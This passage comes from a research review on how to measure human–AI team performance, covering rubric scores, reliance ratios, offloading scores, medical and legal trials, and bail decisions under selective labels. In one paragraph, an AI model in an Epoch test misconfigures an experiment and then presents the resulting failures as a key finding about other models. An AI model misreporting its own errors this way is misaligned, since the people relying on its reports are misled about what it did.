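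The result also depends on how the researchers combined each team's proposals into one score. They used the average rating. If they had added a bonus of 0.1 points per proposal, late access would have beaten no AI by a statistically significant margin. A bonus of 0.46 points would have erased the advantage of early over late access. The researchers had told the teams that quantity would count to a lesser extent, but their main score gave no credit for it. Teams that submitted more proposals may therefore have been responding sensibly to the instructions. Hullman and colleagues raise the same difficulty about payoffs that participants don't know.

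Vaccaro and colleagues' finding that teams do relatively better at creating than at deciding depends on scores of this kind.

### Pass marks and graded scores

A rubric can produce a graded score, such as 15 points out of 22, or a pass/fail judgment, such as whether the work is good enough to use. The two can give very different impressions of the same work.

The research group Epoch AI tests models on tasks from its own work and grades them by the standard it expects of its employees. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, reports a November test of six models. None met the standard on any task, so pass/fail grading did not distinguish them. But on the graded score, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 averaged 82 percent and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra 65 percent, although the two models roughly tie on Epoch's index of benchmark results.

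The more useful measure depends on what happens to the work next. A manager who wants to hand over a task without checking the result needs a model whose work passes. If an employee will correct and finish the draft, the graded score is more informative, but the manager would learn more from how long the corrections take.

A graded score can also make work look closer to acceptable than it is. In *We tried to automate Epoch*, Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) describe an earlier round in which the two leading models each met 65 percent of the rubric items. They warn that this doesn't mean the models are 65 percent of the way to automating the work, because the items met may be the easier ones. In one task, GPT-6 Astra had to run a small experiment on other AI models. It set their output limit too low, so 22 percent of the runs returned no answer, then presented these failures as a key finding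 about what those models could do. A report with an error like this could meet most rubric items and still have a worthless conclusion.

The absence of passes in the October results also needs careful interpretation, because Epoch had removed a simple chart-making task before publication on the grounds that a model could usually do it acceptably on the first try. If Epoch removes tasks once models can do them, the remaining tasks will tend to be ones that models fail, however good the models become. A series of such tests could show no passes even while Epoch gives models more and more of its work.

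Mantell and Stewart (2026) explain the October design in *The Epoch Brief*. Each model had its own workspace and about as much context as a new employee, and it attempted each of 11 tasks once without human help. The November results are also for AI working alone, so they don't show how well an Epoch employee would do with the same model or how much time she would save.

The Remote Labor Index scores AI by the share of freelance projects on which human evaluators judge its work to be at least as good as a paid professional's. According to the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*, the best score rose from 2.5 percent when the index came out to 15.8 percent with Claude Fable 5. This measure also leaves out people who work with AI, and it counts a project that narrowly missed the professional standard the same as a useless one.

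Whether a study finds an effect can depend on where researchers set the pass mark. In the second task at Gap, some employees had learned to treat Copilot as a "thought partner", while others had received ordinary training on its features. The first group averaged 18.1 points and the second 17.3, a difference that could easily be due to chance (p = 0.22). But 77 percent of the first group got a perfect score of 20, compared with 62 percent of the second, a statistically significant difference (p = 0.02). With a threshold of 17 points, the difference was not significant. The researchers chose the perfect-score threshold after they saw how many documents had reached it, and they describe this analysis as exploratory.

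### Trials that compare people, models and both together

Several medical trials have scored all three on open-ended questions, although they used models that are now far behind the best.

Goh, Gallo and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*, gave 50 physicians up to six written cases and an hour to work on them. Half could use GPT-4 as well as their usual resources. Graders who didn't know which physicians had GPT-4 gave points for plausible diagnoses, the evidence for and against each one, the final diagnosis and the next steps. The median score was 76 percent with GPT-4 and 74 percent without it, a difference that could be due to chance. GPT-4 alone scored 92 percent.

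The large gap between the AI-alone score and the score of physicians using GPT-4 could reflect a failure to use good advice, but it could also reflect differences in how the model was used. For the AI-alone score, the researchers gave GPT-4 the complete case and a carefully written prompt. The physicians decided for themselves what to type and when to consult it. The AI-alone score therefore includes the researchers' skill at prompting, and the physicians might never have seen the answers that scored 92 percent. Comparing final scores can't separate physicians who rejected good advice from those who never received it.

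The same group found a benefit in a later trial, *GPT-4 assistance for improvement of physician performance on patient care tasks* (2025). The 92 physicians decided how to manage a patient's care, which often has no single right answer. Those with GPT-4 scored 6.5 percentage points higher than those without it, and about the same as GPT-4 alone. This is good evidence of augmentation but not of complementary performance. The physicians with GPT-4 also spent about two minutes longer on each case, so some of the gain might have come from the extra time.

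Members of the public did much worse with chatbots. In *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026) gave 1,298 people in Britain descriptions of medical problems and asked what might be wrong and where to seek help. Some could consult one of three language models, and a control group could use whatever they normally would, such as a search engine.

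| | Named a relevant condition | Chose the right kind of care |
|---|---|---|
| Models alone | 94.9% | 56.3% |
| People with a model | Less than 34.5% | Less than 44.2% |

People with a model did no better than the control group on either question. The models received the full description when tested alone, but people often left out important details when they described the problem themselves. In most conversations the model mentioned a relevant condition, but people didn't always include it in their answer. Better judgment about when to trust the advice would have fixed only this second problem.

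The law students in Worledge and colleagues' study did about as well as their AI assistant. They didn't have to know what to ask or tell it, because it read the whole court file and answered the same questions about every case. This may partly explain their better results, but they also had training, and their task had much narrower questions. A trial that gave people the same model either as a chatbot or as an assistant that reads the file and answers set questions could test how much the conversation itself worsens people's results.

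### Paying to use a model

When there is no single recommendation to accept or reject, researchers can measure whether people choose to use the model. Anthis, Cha and colleagues (2026), in *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty*, first showed 577 people ten attempts by an AI tool to draw diagrams from written prompts. Depending on the group, the tool failed on one, three or five of the ten, and the failures were on either the simplest or the most complex diagrams.

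Participants then saw new diagrams and bid for the chance to use the tool, earning $0.50 if it drew the diagram correctly from their prompt. After each bid, the software drew a random price. If the bid was at least as high as the price, the participant paid the price, not the bid, and used the tool. People therefore had no reason to bid more or less than the chance was worth to them. For someone who cares only about the average payoff, the chance is worth $0.50 times her estimated probability of success.

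The average bid was 27 cents after one failure, 24 cents after three and 21 cents after five. People who expected the tool to keep succeeding at the rate they had seen would have bid 45, 35 and 25 cents. Participants bid less than this, and lowered their bids less as failures increased. This may not be under-reliance, because the demonstrations used prompts supposedly written by someone else, and participants may have doubted that their own would work as well. They may also have disliked the risk of losing money or the effort of writing a prompt. A researcher can't tell whether a bid was too low without knowing how often that participant's own prompts succeed.

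Anthis and colleagues had expected failures on simple diagrams to put people off more than failures on complex ones, since a tool that fails at easy things is harder to predict. Average bids were 23 cents after simple failures and 25 cents after complex ones, a difference that could be due to chance.

A bid measures reliance before the work starts, so it can't show whether people would notice a mistake in the finished diagram or how much of a larger project they would leave to the tool.

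### How much of the work did the AI take over?

Padmakumar, Ibrahim and colleagues (2026), in *Offloading Score*, measure how much of the work a person hands over. Their method starts from a recording of keystrokes, clicks and screenshots, which software divides into steps, such as fixing a feature or writing a file of instructions. For each step that involved AI, a simulation then estimates the steps an average person would have needed to reach the same result without it. If the person took *n* steps with AI and would have needed *m* without it,

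offloading score = (*m* − *n*) / *m*.

Suppose a developer builds a web page in six steps and uses AI for two of them. Without AI, those two steps would have taken five and three steps, so the whole workflow would have taken 4 + 5 + 3 = 12 steps. Her score is (12 − 6) / 12 = 0.5. A colleague who had the AI write the same amount of code, but planned and checked each part herself, would have a lower score, even though the count of AI-written lines would be the same for both.

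Since nobody observes the workflow without AI, the researchers checked the simulated one in several ways. People gave more than 85 percent of a sample of its steps at least 3 out of 5 for plausibility. The simulated workflows were closer to real human workflows for the same task than to workflows for related tasks. When the researchers edited 5, 10 and 20 percent of a workflow to remove AI-assisted steps, the average score fell by 6.9, 9.0 and 12.9 percent. The score stayed about the same when they reworded the steps or used a different model for the simulation.

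To test the offloading score, researchers asked 40 freelance developers to build web applications with any AI tools they liked, giving half of them one hour and the other half four. Earlier research found that people rely more on tools under time pressure, so a good measure of reliance should be higher in the one-hour group. The offloading score was 0.451 with one hour and 0.308 with four (p = 0.018). The share of code that came from AI was 15.2 percent with one hour and 5.2 percent with four, but the difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.072). The developers' ratings of their mental effort hardly differed between the groups.

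The researchers conclude that the offloading score captures reliance better than the older measures, but with 20 developers in each group, the evidence is weak. The share of AI code was almost three times as high under time pressure. The difference between a p-value just below 0.05 and one just above it doesn't show that the first measure is better.

Time pressure can also raise the score without any change in how people use AI. If the developer in the example hurries and skips two steps she would have done herself, such as testing the page, her workflow has four steps with AI and ten without it. Her score rises to (10 − 4) / 10 = 0.6, even though AI still saves her six steps. The score also counts every step equally, so an hour of planning can count as much as a minute of formatting.

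Padmakumar and colleagues asked each developer ten questions about how the finished code worked. Developers with higher offloading scores generally understood their code less well, and the researchers suggest that an organization could set a maximum score, beyond which understanding becomes unacceptably poor. But one group with moderate to high scores still understood their code well because they had used the AI to learn about unfamiliar parts of the task. A fixed limit would wrongly count some of them as over-reliant. It would also miss a developer who offloads little but accepts one serious mistake.

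### Complete work that is wrong

Delegating more to AI can produce work that looks more finished but is less likely to be valid. In *Impact of Expertise and Trust on AI-assisted Work*, Ma, Koedinger and colleagues (2026) watched 20 professionals, ranging from designers to experienced data scientists, work on a test that a large software company had used to hire data scientists. Participants had 30 minutes to build a model that predicts which employees will leave a company, using an AI agent that could write and run code.

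Participants were told in the instructions that the data didn't record who had left, so they had to invent a stand-in label. The agent usually did this circularly. For example, it might label everyone who works more than 50 hours a week as likely to leave, then "predict" that label from working hours. Such a model can be right more than 90 percent of the time and still provide no evidence about who will leave. Data scientists call this *label leakage*. It occurred in 11 of the 20 submissions, only 15 of which contained a trained model.

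The researchers scored *completeness* (how much of the task the person finished) separately from *validity* (whether the analysis supported its conclusions). Participants who delegated more to the agent finished more of the task but were more likely to submit an invalid analysis. Experts more often broke the problem into parts and checked the agent's work, and they finished less in the time available.

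A single total score could have reversed this result. Suppose avoiding leakage is one of ten items in a rubric. Someone who lets the agent do everything might get 9 out of 10 for an analysis that leakage has made worthless. An expert who runs out of time might get 5 for an analysis that a colleague could safely continue. Giving leakage more points would help, but the researcher would have to know how many. With separate scores, a reader can see both that the expert's work is unfinished and that the other analysis has leakage.

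The study is small, and the researchers present its findings as hypotheses for larger ones. Participants chose how much to delegate, so those who delegated more may have differed in other ways, most obviously in expertise. Participants also had less time than job applicants, who got several days for the same assignment. With more time, the experts might have both checked their work and finished it.

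Participants' stated willingness to delegate was only weakly related to how involved they stayed during the task. Those who trusted the agent more felt more confident and satisfied and found the work less demanding, but their submissions didn't get higher ratings.

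## How the design of an experiment changes the result

The same AI can look helpful in one experiment and useless in another, even if people respond to its advice in the same way. Much depends on when participants see the advice, which cases they judge, and whether they learn the right answers.

### Answering first or seeing the advice from the start

In a sequential protocol, participants answer before they see the advice, so the researcher can count every change of answer and use the counts to calculate the relative reliance ratios. But people who have just committed to an answer may defend it, and few workplaces ask for an answer before showing the software's recommendation. In a concurrent protocol, participants see the advice from the start. This is more realistic and takes less time, but the researcher can't tell whether a person who agrees with the AI followed its advice.

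Most experiments are concurrent. Berger, Burton and colleagues (2026), in *Fostering human learning is crucial for boosting human–AI synergy*, coded the design behind each of the 370 results in Vaccaro and colleagues' meta-analysis. Of these, 236 came from concurrent designs, 114 from sequential designs, and 20 from other arrangements, such as advice on request.

Tejeda, Kumar and colleagues (2022), in *AI-Assisted Decision-making*, tried both protocols on the same task. Participants sorted distorted photographs into 16 categories with help from one of three AIs: one less accurate than people, one about as accurate, and one more accurate. Sixty people saw the advice from the start and got 57, 62 and 68 percent right with the three AIs, in that order. Another 75 people answered first and got 56, 61 and 65 percent right. The researchers found no evidence of a difference between the protocols,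 but with 20 to 25 people per AI in each group, they could easily have missed a difference of a few points. Fogliato and colleagues' experiment on predicting re-arrests also found no clear difference in accuracy, though two groups can be similarly accurate and still respond differently to right and wrong advice.

Whether people answer before using the AI may also affect how two AIs compare. In *ChatBench*, Chang, Anderson and Hofman (2025) had people answer multiple-choice questions by chatting with either GPT-4o or Llama-3.1-8b, and randomly assigned them to answer on their own first or go directly to the AI. GPT-4o alone scored 25 points higher than Llama alone. People using GPT-4o scored 9 points higher than people using Llama when they went directly to the AI, and 5 points higher when they answered first. A smaller gap would be expected if people who answer first hold on to their own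 answers, though the 4-point difference may be due to chance.

Only the group that answered before using the AI could show how individual answers changed. *ChatBench* reports that 54 percent of wrong first answers became right with the AI's help, and 10 percent of right ones became wrong.

### Comparing people with and without advice

Researchers can avoid asking for a first answer by giving the same cases to a separate group that gets no advice. The default judgments study did this with law students. *Same Performance, Hidden Bias* (2026) randomly assigned participants to work without AI or with one of four kinds of AI assistance. All the groups judged whether a theme was present in a text, and 290 people remained in the analysis.

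Randomly assigning people to work with or without AI advice fairly tests whether the advice helps on average, but it doesn't show whose answers changed. Suppose unassisted people get 60 percent of scans right and assisted people get 75 percent. The advice may have corrected 15 percent of all answers without making any right answers wrong, or it may have corrected 40 percent and made 25 percent wrong.

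Separating right advice from wrong advice narrows the possibilities. Suppose that on scans where the AI is right, unassisted people score 60 percent and assisted people score 80 percent. If right advice never makes anyone abandon a right answer, the whole gain comes from people who would otherwise have been wrong. They switched to the right answer in (80 − 60) / (100 − 60) = 50 percent of cases, which is the group's relative AI reliance.

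That figure still doesn't describe any one person, because everyone might switch half the time, or half the people might always switch and the others might never switch. A researcher could instead have each person judge the same cases twice, weeks apart, once with advice and once without, as some of the radiologists did in Agarwal and colleagues' study. This takes much longer, and people may remember the cases.

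### Estimating the answer a person would have given

Tejeda and colleagues built a statistical model to estimate individual reliance under a concurrent protocol. Their participants had the AI's help on 192 photographs and no help on another 64. The unassisted answers show how able each person is and how hard each photograph is. If θ is the probability that a person would label a photograph correctly alone, then

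log[θ / (1 − θ)] = *s* × ability − difficulty,

where *s* measures how sharply the photograph separates more able people from less able ones. The model treats all wrong labels as equally likely.

It then adds the advice. If the person's hidden answer matches the AI's, she keeps it. If not, she switches to the AI's answer with probability *r*. When the AI is right, her chance of being right is therefore

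θ + (1 − θ) × *r*.

If θ is 0.6 and she is right in 80 percent of the cases where the AI is right, *r* must be 0.5. Of those cases, she agrees with the AI in 80 percent, but she would have given the same answer alone in 60 percent.

The model lets *r* vary with the person, the AI, the AI's displayed confidence and the person's own confidence, which is also estimated. People switched more often when they were unsure, when the AI displayed high confidence, and when the AI was more accurate overall. The sequential group, whose switches the researchers could observe directly, showed the same pattern, although the exact rates differed. This is good evidence that the model captures the main tendencies, at least for tasks like this one.

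But for given levels of confidence, the model uses the same *r* for right and wrong advice, so it leaves out people who look again and see that the AI has mistaken a bear for a dog. The model also assumes that people study the photograph as carefully with the answer on the screen as without it. If they don't, their lower effort will look like switching.

The method still needs some unassisted answers. *Decoding AI's Nudge* (2024) describes another model that learns from separate unassisted decisions. When the model has no information about a person, it treats them as average.

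### How the choice of cases sets the outcome

Suppose a person is right on 70 percent of yes-or-no cases on her own, and her mistakes are unrelated to the AI's. She switches to the AI's answer 60 percent of the time when only the AI is right, and 20 percent of the time when only she is right. The table shows what happens if only the AI's accuracy changes.

| AI alone | Team | Better of the two alone | Team's lead |
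|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 72.0% | 70% | 2.0 points |
| 70% | 78.4% | 70% | 8.4 points |
| 80% | 81.6% | 80% | 1.6 points |
| 90% | 84.8% | 90% | −5.2 points |

She handles advice equally well in every row, but an experimenter would report a large success with an AI that is right 70 percent of the time and a failure with one that is right 90 percent of the time. In Lai and Tan's experiment, the AI was so much more accurate than people that complementary performance was almost impossible. Bansal and colleagues chose questions on which people and the AI were about equally accurate, which makes complementary performance easiest to achieve.

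Experimenters also often include extra wrong advice, as Schemmer and colleagues did with their hotel reviews, because an accurate AI makes too few mistakes to study. This gives better estimates of how people respond to wrong advice, but it lowers the AI's score. The person in the table would beat an AI that was right on half the laboratory cases, but would fall 5.2 points behind the same AI at work if it was right 90 percent of the time there.

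Researchers can correct for this if they report accuracy separately for right and wrong advice. The person in the table is right 88 percent of the time when the advice is right and 56 percent when it is wrong. If *a* is the AI's accuracy in real use, as a fraction, then

team accuracy = *a* × 88% + (1 − *a*) × 56%.

For an AI that is right 90 percent of the time, this gives the 84.8 percent in the table. The correction assumes that people respond to advice in the same way however often it is wrong. But in Tejeda and colleagues' experiment, where participants learned the right answer after each photograph, they relied more on the more accurate AIs. An experiment with many added mistakes may therefore underestimate how much people would follow the AI in practice.

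Even on a fixed set of questions, the AI's score alone depends on how researchers ask them. Chang and colleagues tested their models both with instructions to answer with a single letter and without any restriction on format. The scores of people using the AI differed from the letter-only scores by an average of 21 points, and from the unrestricted scores by 10. The choice of baseline could therefore change whether a person using the AI appears to outperform the AI alone.

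### When the AI overpredicts a rare disease

Two AIs that are wrong equally often can still make different kinds of mistakes. In *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI*, von Felten, Schöning and colleagues (2025) studied one such difference by having 46 people diagnose fictitious patients with a cold, influenza or dengue fever. The researchers trained one AI on equal numbers of patients with each disease and another on data in which about 90 percent of patients had dengue, a problem called *class imbalance*. On the same test data, the balanced AI was right 82 percent of the time and the unbalanced one 73 percent. The researchers then picked 30 right and 30 wrong predictions from each, so both AIs were right half the time in the experiment. Participants gave a diagnosis before and after seeing the AI's advice.

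| | Balanced AI | Unbalanced AI |
|---|---|---|
| Relative AI reliance | 55% | 12% |
| Relative self-reliance | 58% | 75% |

Both differences are statistically significant. With the unbalanced AI, participants gave up a right answer after wrong advice 25 percent of the time, but corrected a wrong answer after right advice only 12 percent of the time. The researchers conclude that class imbalance makes it harder for people to rely on AI appropriately.

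The choice of cases makes this result hard to interpret. The instructions described dengue as very rare in Europe, with only six locally acquired cases. But the researchers had generated as many fictitious patients with dengue as with colds, and the cases for the unbalanced AI included even more dengue. The symptoms were also deliberately unspecific. Participants who believed the instructions therefore had good reason to reject almost every diagnosis of dengue, but whenever the patient did have dengue, the ratios counted that rejection as a failure to accept correct advice.

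The researchers also tested whether the AI affected *base-rate neglect*, the tendency to give too little weight to how common something is. The odds that participants chose dengue over a cold fell by about 21 percent after advice from the balanced AI and rose by about 58 percent after advice from the unbalanced AI.

As participants worked through the cases, their first answers, given before they saw the AI's advice, also shifted toward dengue with the unbalanced AI and away from it with the balanced AI. The researchers added this analysis after registering their plans, so the result needs replicating. If it replicates, first answers in a sequential protocol are fully unaided only at the beginning. Later ones partly reflect what the person has learned from earlier advice, whether or not that advice was right.

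### Whether people can learn from their mistakes

In most experiments, people have little chance to learn when the AI is wrong. Berger and colleagues found that only 10 of the 74 studies in the meta-analysis gave participants the right answers during the main task. Those 10 studies provided 98 of the 370 results. Participants typically judged about 30 cases in one session, without practice.

Berger and colleagues then estimated, in standard deviations, how much better teams performed than the person alone or the AI alone, whichever was better. The table gives 95 percent intervals in brackets.

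| | With feedback | Without feedback |
|---|---|---|
| All results | 0.12 (−0.28 to 0.34) | −0.17 (−0.37 to 0.00) |
| AI explained its advice | 0.30 (−0.18 to 0.48) | −0.31 (−0.48 to −0.11) |
| AI gave no explanation | −0.02 (−0.41 to 0.28) | −0.14 (−0.40 to 0.10) |

Among experiments with explanations, teams did 0.60 standard deviations better when participants got feedback (interval 0 to 0.94). Without explanations, feedback made no detectable difference. Berger and colleagues suggest that explanations help only if feedback lets people learn when to trust the AI.

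It is plausible that feedback affects whether explanations help, but the evidence is tentative. Only the negative estimate for explanations without feedback is clearly different from zero. The estimate for explanations with feedback uses just 24 results, and none of the studies randomly varied whether people got feedback. Bansal and colleagues' experiment, one of the few with both explanations and feedback, found no added benefit from explanations, even though it matched people and the AI evenly, which by itself makes a good result more likely. When Berger and colleagues repeated their analysis with each of the factors from the original meta-analysis, the direction of the results stayed the same, but studies with feedback may still differ from the others in ways that nobody coded.

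The data are also somewhat uncertain, because the supplement's table of studies with feedback lists 11 publications and 137 results, while the main text reports 10 studies and 98 results.

Most of the studies report only an average over all cases, which combines early decisions with those made after people had time to learn, so feedback could help more than these estimates suggest. Berger and colleagues had case-by-case data for three studies, in which people learned to side with the more accurate AI if they had informative signals about it. An experiment that randomly assigned participants to get feedback or not, with and without explanations, would be a much better test.

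### Separating ability from difficulty

A person's score also depends on which questions she gets. Suppose she answers 70 percent of easy questions correctly on her own and 70 percent of hard questions correctly with an AI. Her scores are the same, but the AI may have helped her a great deal.

Riedl and Weidmann (2025), in *Quantifying Human-AI Synergy*, use an *item response model* to correct for this. Such models, which Tejeda and colleagues also use for unaided answers, estimate people's ability and the difficulty of questions together. Riedl and Weidmann give each person one ability for working alone (θ) and another for working with AI (κ). In outline,

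log odds of a right answer alone = θ − difficulty

log odds of a right answer with AI = κ − difficulty.

Suppose the easy questions in the example have a difficulty of 0 and the hard ones 1. A score of 70 percent corresponds to log odds of about 0.85, so θ is 0.85 and κ is 1.85. She would get only 46 percent of the hard questions right on her own, so the AI raises her score on them by 24 points.

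Riedl and Weidmann applied the model to data from 667 people who answered reasoning questions with and without the two language models used in *ChatBench*. After adjusting for ability and difficulty, they estimate that GPT-4o raised people's accuracy by 29 percentage points and Llama-3.1-8B by 23. People with lower solo ability gained the most, but those with higher solo ability still did best overall.

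They call these gains "synergy", but they compare people using AI with people working alone and not with the AI alone, so the gains show augmentation. Vaccaro and Berger use "synergy" for teams that beat both the person and the AI. The difference matters because, on the math questions in *ChatBench*, people with GPT-4o did much better than people alone but worse than GPT-4o alone.

*Claims of emergence in AI should be grounded in information decomposition* (2026) reports later estimates from the same project. A model with separate abilities for working alone and working with AI predicted the answers better than a model with a single ability, by about five times the standard error of the difference. A test of how well someone works alone is therefore an incomplete guide to how well they will work with AI. People who were better at inferring what others know and think did better when working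 with AI, but not when working alone.

People also improved on questions that the AI couldn't solve alone, by 0.80 (interval 0.59 to 1.01). On a log-odds scale, this would raise a person's chance of being right from 40 to about 60 percent. The paper takes this as evidence that people and AI together produce something neither has alone, because people couldn't have improved on these questions by copying the AI's answer.

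The results in *ChatBench* don't clearly show how much people add to the AI's performance. Chang and colleagues looked at questions that the AI alone almost always got wrong but people using it got right. In nearly half of the conversations where this happened, the AI had given the person the right answer. The person may have helped by wording the question differently, which would be a real contribution. But the AI's answers also vary by chance, and people who attempt a question twice may correct themselves. A control group that answered twice without AI would show how much a second attempt contributes.

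The two abilities don't show how people handle right and wrong advice. Someone could have a high κ because she asks good questions or because she accepts most of what a good AI tells her. Her κ might also differ with another AI.

### What a study should record and report

Researchers can calculate most of the measures from the same table of data, with one row for each decision.

| Record or report | Why it is needed |
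|---|---|
| The case, the right answer, the AI's advice and the final decision | Accuracy, adherence, and override rates for right and wrong advice |
| A first answer, or unassisted answers to the same cases from a control group | The human baseline; only first answers give each person's reliance ratios |
| An identifier for each person and the order of her cases | Individual comparisons, question difficulty and learning |
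| Probabilities from the person and the AI, where possible | Brier scores and the effect of different costs |
| What participants knew about the AI's accuracy, the payoffs and the right answers | Whether they could have made better decisions |
| How the researchers chose the cases, and the AI's accuracy on them and in real use | Correcting for added mistakes |

When an AI gives advice in a conversation, researchers have to decide what it finally recommended. *College students' metacognitive awareness of generative-AI reliance* coded the final recommendation from the transcripts. It recorded separately whether each participant's final answer matched the recommendation, whether the participant had changed their answer to match it, and whether they had accepted a wrong recommendation.

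Reports should give the scores of the person, the AI and the team on the same cases, and show the results for right and wrong advice side by side. Some of the experiments in Raees and Papangelis's review didn't do this. Publishing the individual decisions would also let others calculate measures that the original researchers didn't use, but Berger and colleagues found few public datasets that allow this.

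## When the right answer is unknown or only partly observed

Most of the measures described so far need a right answer for every case, but the decision often determines whether anyone learns the right answer. If a judge releases a defendant, the records will show whether police arrest him again, but if she detains him, nobody learns what he would have done. Lakkaraju and colleagues named this the *selective labels* problem in 2017. *From Biased Selective Labels to Pseudo-Labels* (2024) lists examples from medical testing, hiring, lending and policing.

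Suppose a judge decides 200 cases and sees an algorithm's recommendation in a random half of them.

| | 100 cases without advice | 100 cases with advice |
|---|---|---|
| Released, no new crime | 56 | 60 |
| Released, new crime | 14 | 15 |
| Detained | 30 | 25 |

Without advice, the judge was right about 56 of the people she released and wrong about 14. Her accuracy was 86 percent if all 30 people she detained would have committed crimes, and 56 percent if none would have. With advice, her accuracy was between 60 and 85 percent. The crime rate among released people can't replace accuracy as a measure. It is 20 percent both with and without advice, and a judge could lower it by detaining more people.

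### Comparing a judge with and without advice

In *Does AI help humans make better decisions?*, Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues (2025) show that researchers can still find the difference between the two accuracies. They define the right decision by what the defendant would do if released. A judge can then err by releasing someone who commits a new crime or by detaining someone who would not have committed one.

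The table shows the first kind directly. The judge made 14 of these errors without advice and 15 with it, an increase of one. For the second kind, let N be the number of people in each half who would commit no crime if released. Random assignment makes N about the same in both halves. The judge unnecessarily detained N − 56 people without advice and N − 60 with it, which is four fewer whatever N is. Overall, advice therefore prevented three errors per 100 cases:

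change in errors = change in bad releases − change in good releases.

To count an unnecessary detention as more or less serious than a bad release, researchers multiply the last term by its relative cost.

D'Amour (2025), in *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions*, points out that organizations often already track the necessary figures. When both errors count equally, the change in errors is twice the change in bad releases minus the change in all releases. In the example, the change in errors is 2 × 1 − 5 = −3.

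The method rests on three main assumptions. Cases must be randomly assigned to come with or without advice. The advice must affect the defendant's behavior only through the judge's decision, so the defendant shouldn't know whether the judge saw it. Advice in one case must not influence the judge's decisions in others. Researchers don't need to have recorded everything the judge considered, which is a major advantage because she may react to things that aren't in any file.

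The last assumption, that showing a judge the recommendation in one case doesn't affect her decisions in others, is the least secure. Ben-Michael and colleagues used only first arrests, so no defendant appears twice, and they cite earlier evidence from the same trial that is consistent with the assumption. But a judge who sees the recommendation in half her cases could learn which factors it depends on and apply them in the other half. The comparison would then understate the recommendation's effect.

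### Why an algorithm acting alone gives only a range

In such a trial, the algorithm doesn't decide any defendant's case, but researchers can calculate what it would have recommended in each one. D'Amour encountered the problem with this approach when he advised a microlending company. He could check an AI's decision to refuse a loan that a loan officer had approved, because the company knew whether the borrower repaid. He couldn't check its decision to approve a loan that the officer had refused, because no loan had been made.

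Suppose that, in the 100 cases without advice, the algorithm would have detained 20 of the people the judge released. Six of them committed a new crime and 14 didn't, so the algorithm would have made eight more errors than the judge on these 20. It would also have released 10 of the people she detained. On these, it would have made 10 more errors than the judge if all of them would have committed crimes, and 10 fewer if none would have. Across all 100 cases, the algorithm would have made between 2 fewer and 18 more errors than the judge.

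This range is 20 errors wide, twice the number of people the judge detained but the algorithm would have released. Ben-Michael and colleagues narrow the range by combining outcomes from both halves of the trial, but they can't reduce it to a single number without further assumptions.

### Pretrial risk scores in Wisconsin

Ben-Michael and colleagues applied the method to 1,891 first arrests in Dane County, Wisconsin. The algorithm was the Public Safety Assessment (PSA), which scores defendants using their age and criminal history. It recommends either cash bail or a signature bond (release without a deposit). The researchers treat cash bail as the harsher decision, although some defendants pay it and avoid detention.

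The judge's decision matched the PSA's recommendation in 70 percent of cases when the judge had not seen it and in 75 percent when the judge had. The recommendation therefore influenced decisions, but Ben-Michael and colleagues found no significant change in errors. In slides for a talk with the same title, Imai (2025) gives counts that allow a rough check.

| Decision and outcome | Without PSA (943 cases) | With PSA (948 cases) |
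|---|---|---|
| Signature bond, new crime | 211 (22.4%) | 202 (21.3%) |
| Signature bond, no new crime | 494 (52.4%) | 503 (53.1%) |
| Cash bail | 238 (25.2%) | 243 (25.6%) |

Bad releases fell by 1.1 percentage points and good releases rose by 0.7, so errors fell by about 1.7 points, with a 95 percent interval from about 9 points fewer to 5.5 points more. The published estimate will differ somewhat because it adjusts for details of each case and the slides count slightly more new crimes. Ben-Michael and colleagues describe their estimates as relatively precise, but an interval this wide would not rule out a benefit large enough to matter to a court.

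They also conclude that replacing the judge with the PSA would make decisions worse. The PSA would clearly have imposed more unnecessary bail, but it is less clear whether it would have made more errors overall. For new crimes, the judge does detectably better only if an unnecessary bail is at least 1.78 times as bad as a release followed by a crime. If the two are equally bad, the data don't show which does better. In a preprint with the same title, Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues (2024) report a much lower threshold of 0.35 for violent crimes, so the judge did better there even if the two errors are equally bad. Only 5 percent of defendants committed a new violent crime, so a harsh rule mostly affects people who wouldn't have committed one. The PSA did not detectably beat the judge at any ratio between 0.01 and 100.

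The language model Llama 3, given the same facts as the PSA, would also have imposed more unnecessary bail than the judge. But Llama 3 is far behind current models, and it didn't have the judge's other information. The data are also interim, covering about 40 percent of the trial's cases. Other evidence on the PSA is inconsistent. *Supporting Information for Does AI help humans make better decisions?* describes three unpublished before-and-after studies of reforms that included the PSA. Two found more releases without bail and no change in crime, while the third found less crime and fewer missed court dates.

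### When bail doesn't prevent the crime

Ben-Michael and colleagues count cash bail as the right decision for anyone who would commit a crime if released without it, even if bail would not prevent the crime. In the Wisconsin cases without the PSA, 53 of the 238 people who received cash bail still committed a new crime.

*Triage Score* (Imai, Shin and colleagues, 2026) therefore considers what would happen with and without bail. Bail may prevent a crime, cause one, or make no difference because the person would offend either way or not at all. A court can then value bail that prevents a crime more highly than bail that makes no difference.

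This approach assumes that the researchers know everything the judge knew that could help predict the outcome. They argue that this is plausible in their Utah trial of the PSA, which covered 9,855 cases, because judges there decided from paper files that the researchers also obtained. The assumption also lets them estimate, as a single number, how well the PSA would do alone.

Bounds on the difference in error rates would have been almost useless in Utah. Without seeing the PSA, judges imposed cash bail against its recommendation of release in 52.7 percent of all cases, compared with 9.4 percent in Wisconsin. Using outcomes from those cases alone, the bounds would span 105 percentage points in Utah and 19 in Wisconsin. *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (2026) presents the same choice between reporting a range and making a stronger assumption about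 what the judge saw.

### How many cases it takes to rule out luck

Even when researchers observe every outcome, a sound policy can do worse than a poor one by chance. Suppose a careful loan officer approves loans with a 10 percent risk of default, and a careless one approves otherwise identical loans with a 15 percent risk. After 50 loans each, the careless officer has about an 18 percent chance of having fewer defaults.

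For an 80 percent chance of detecting a difference between two rates, p₁ and p₂, at the usual level of significance, each group needs about

7.84 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

cases. For the loan officers, this is 7.84 × (0.09 + 0.1275) / 0.0025, or about 680 loans each. Halving the difference between the rates roughly quadruples the number.

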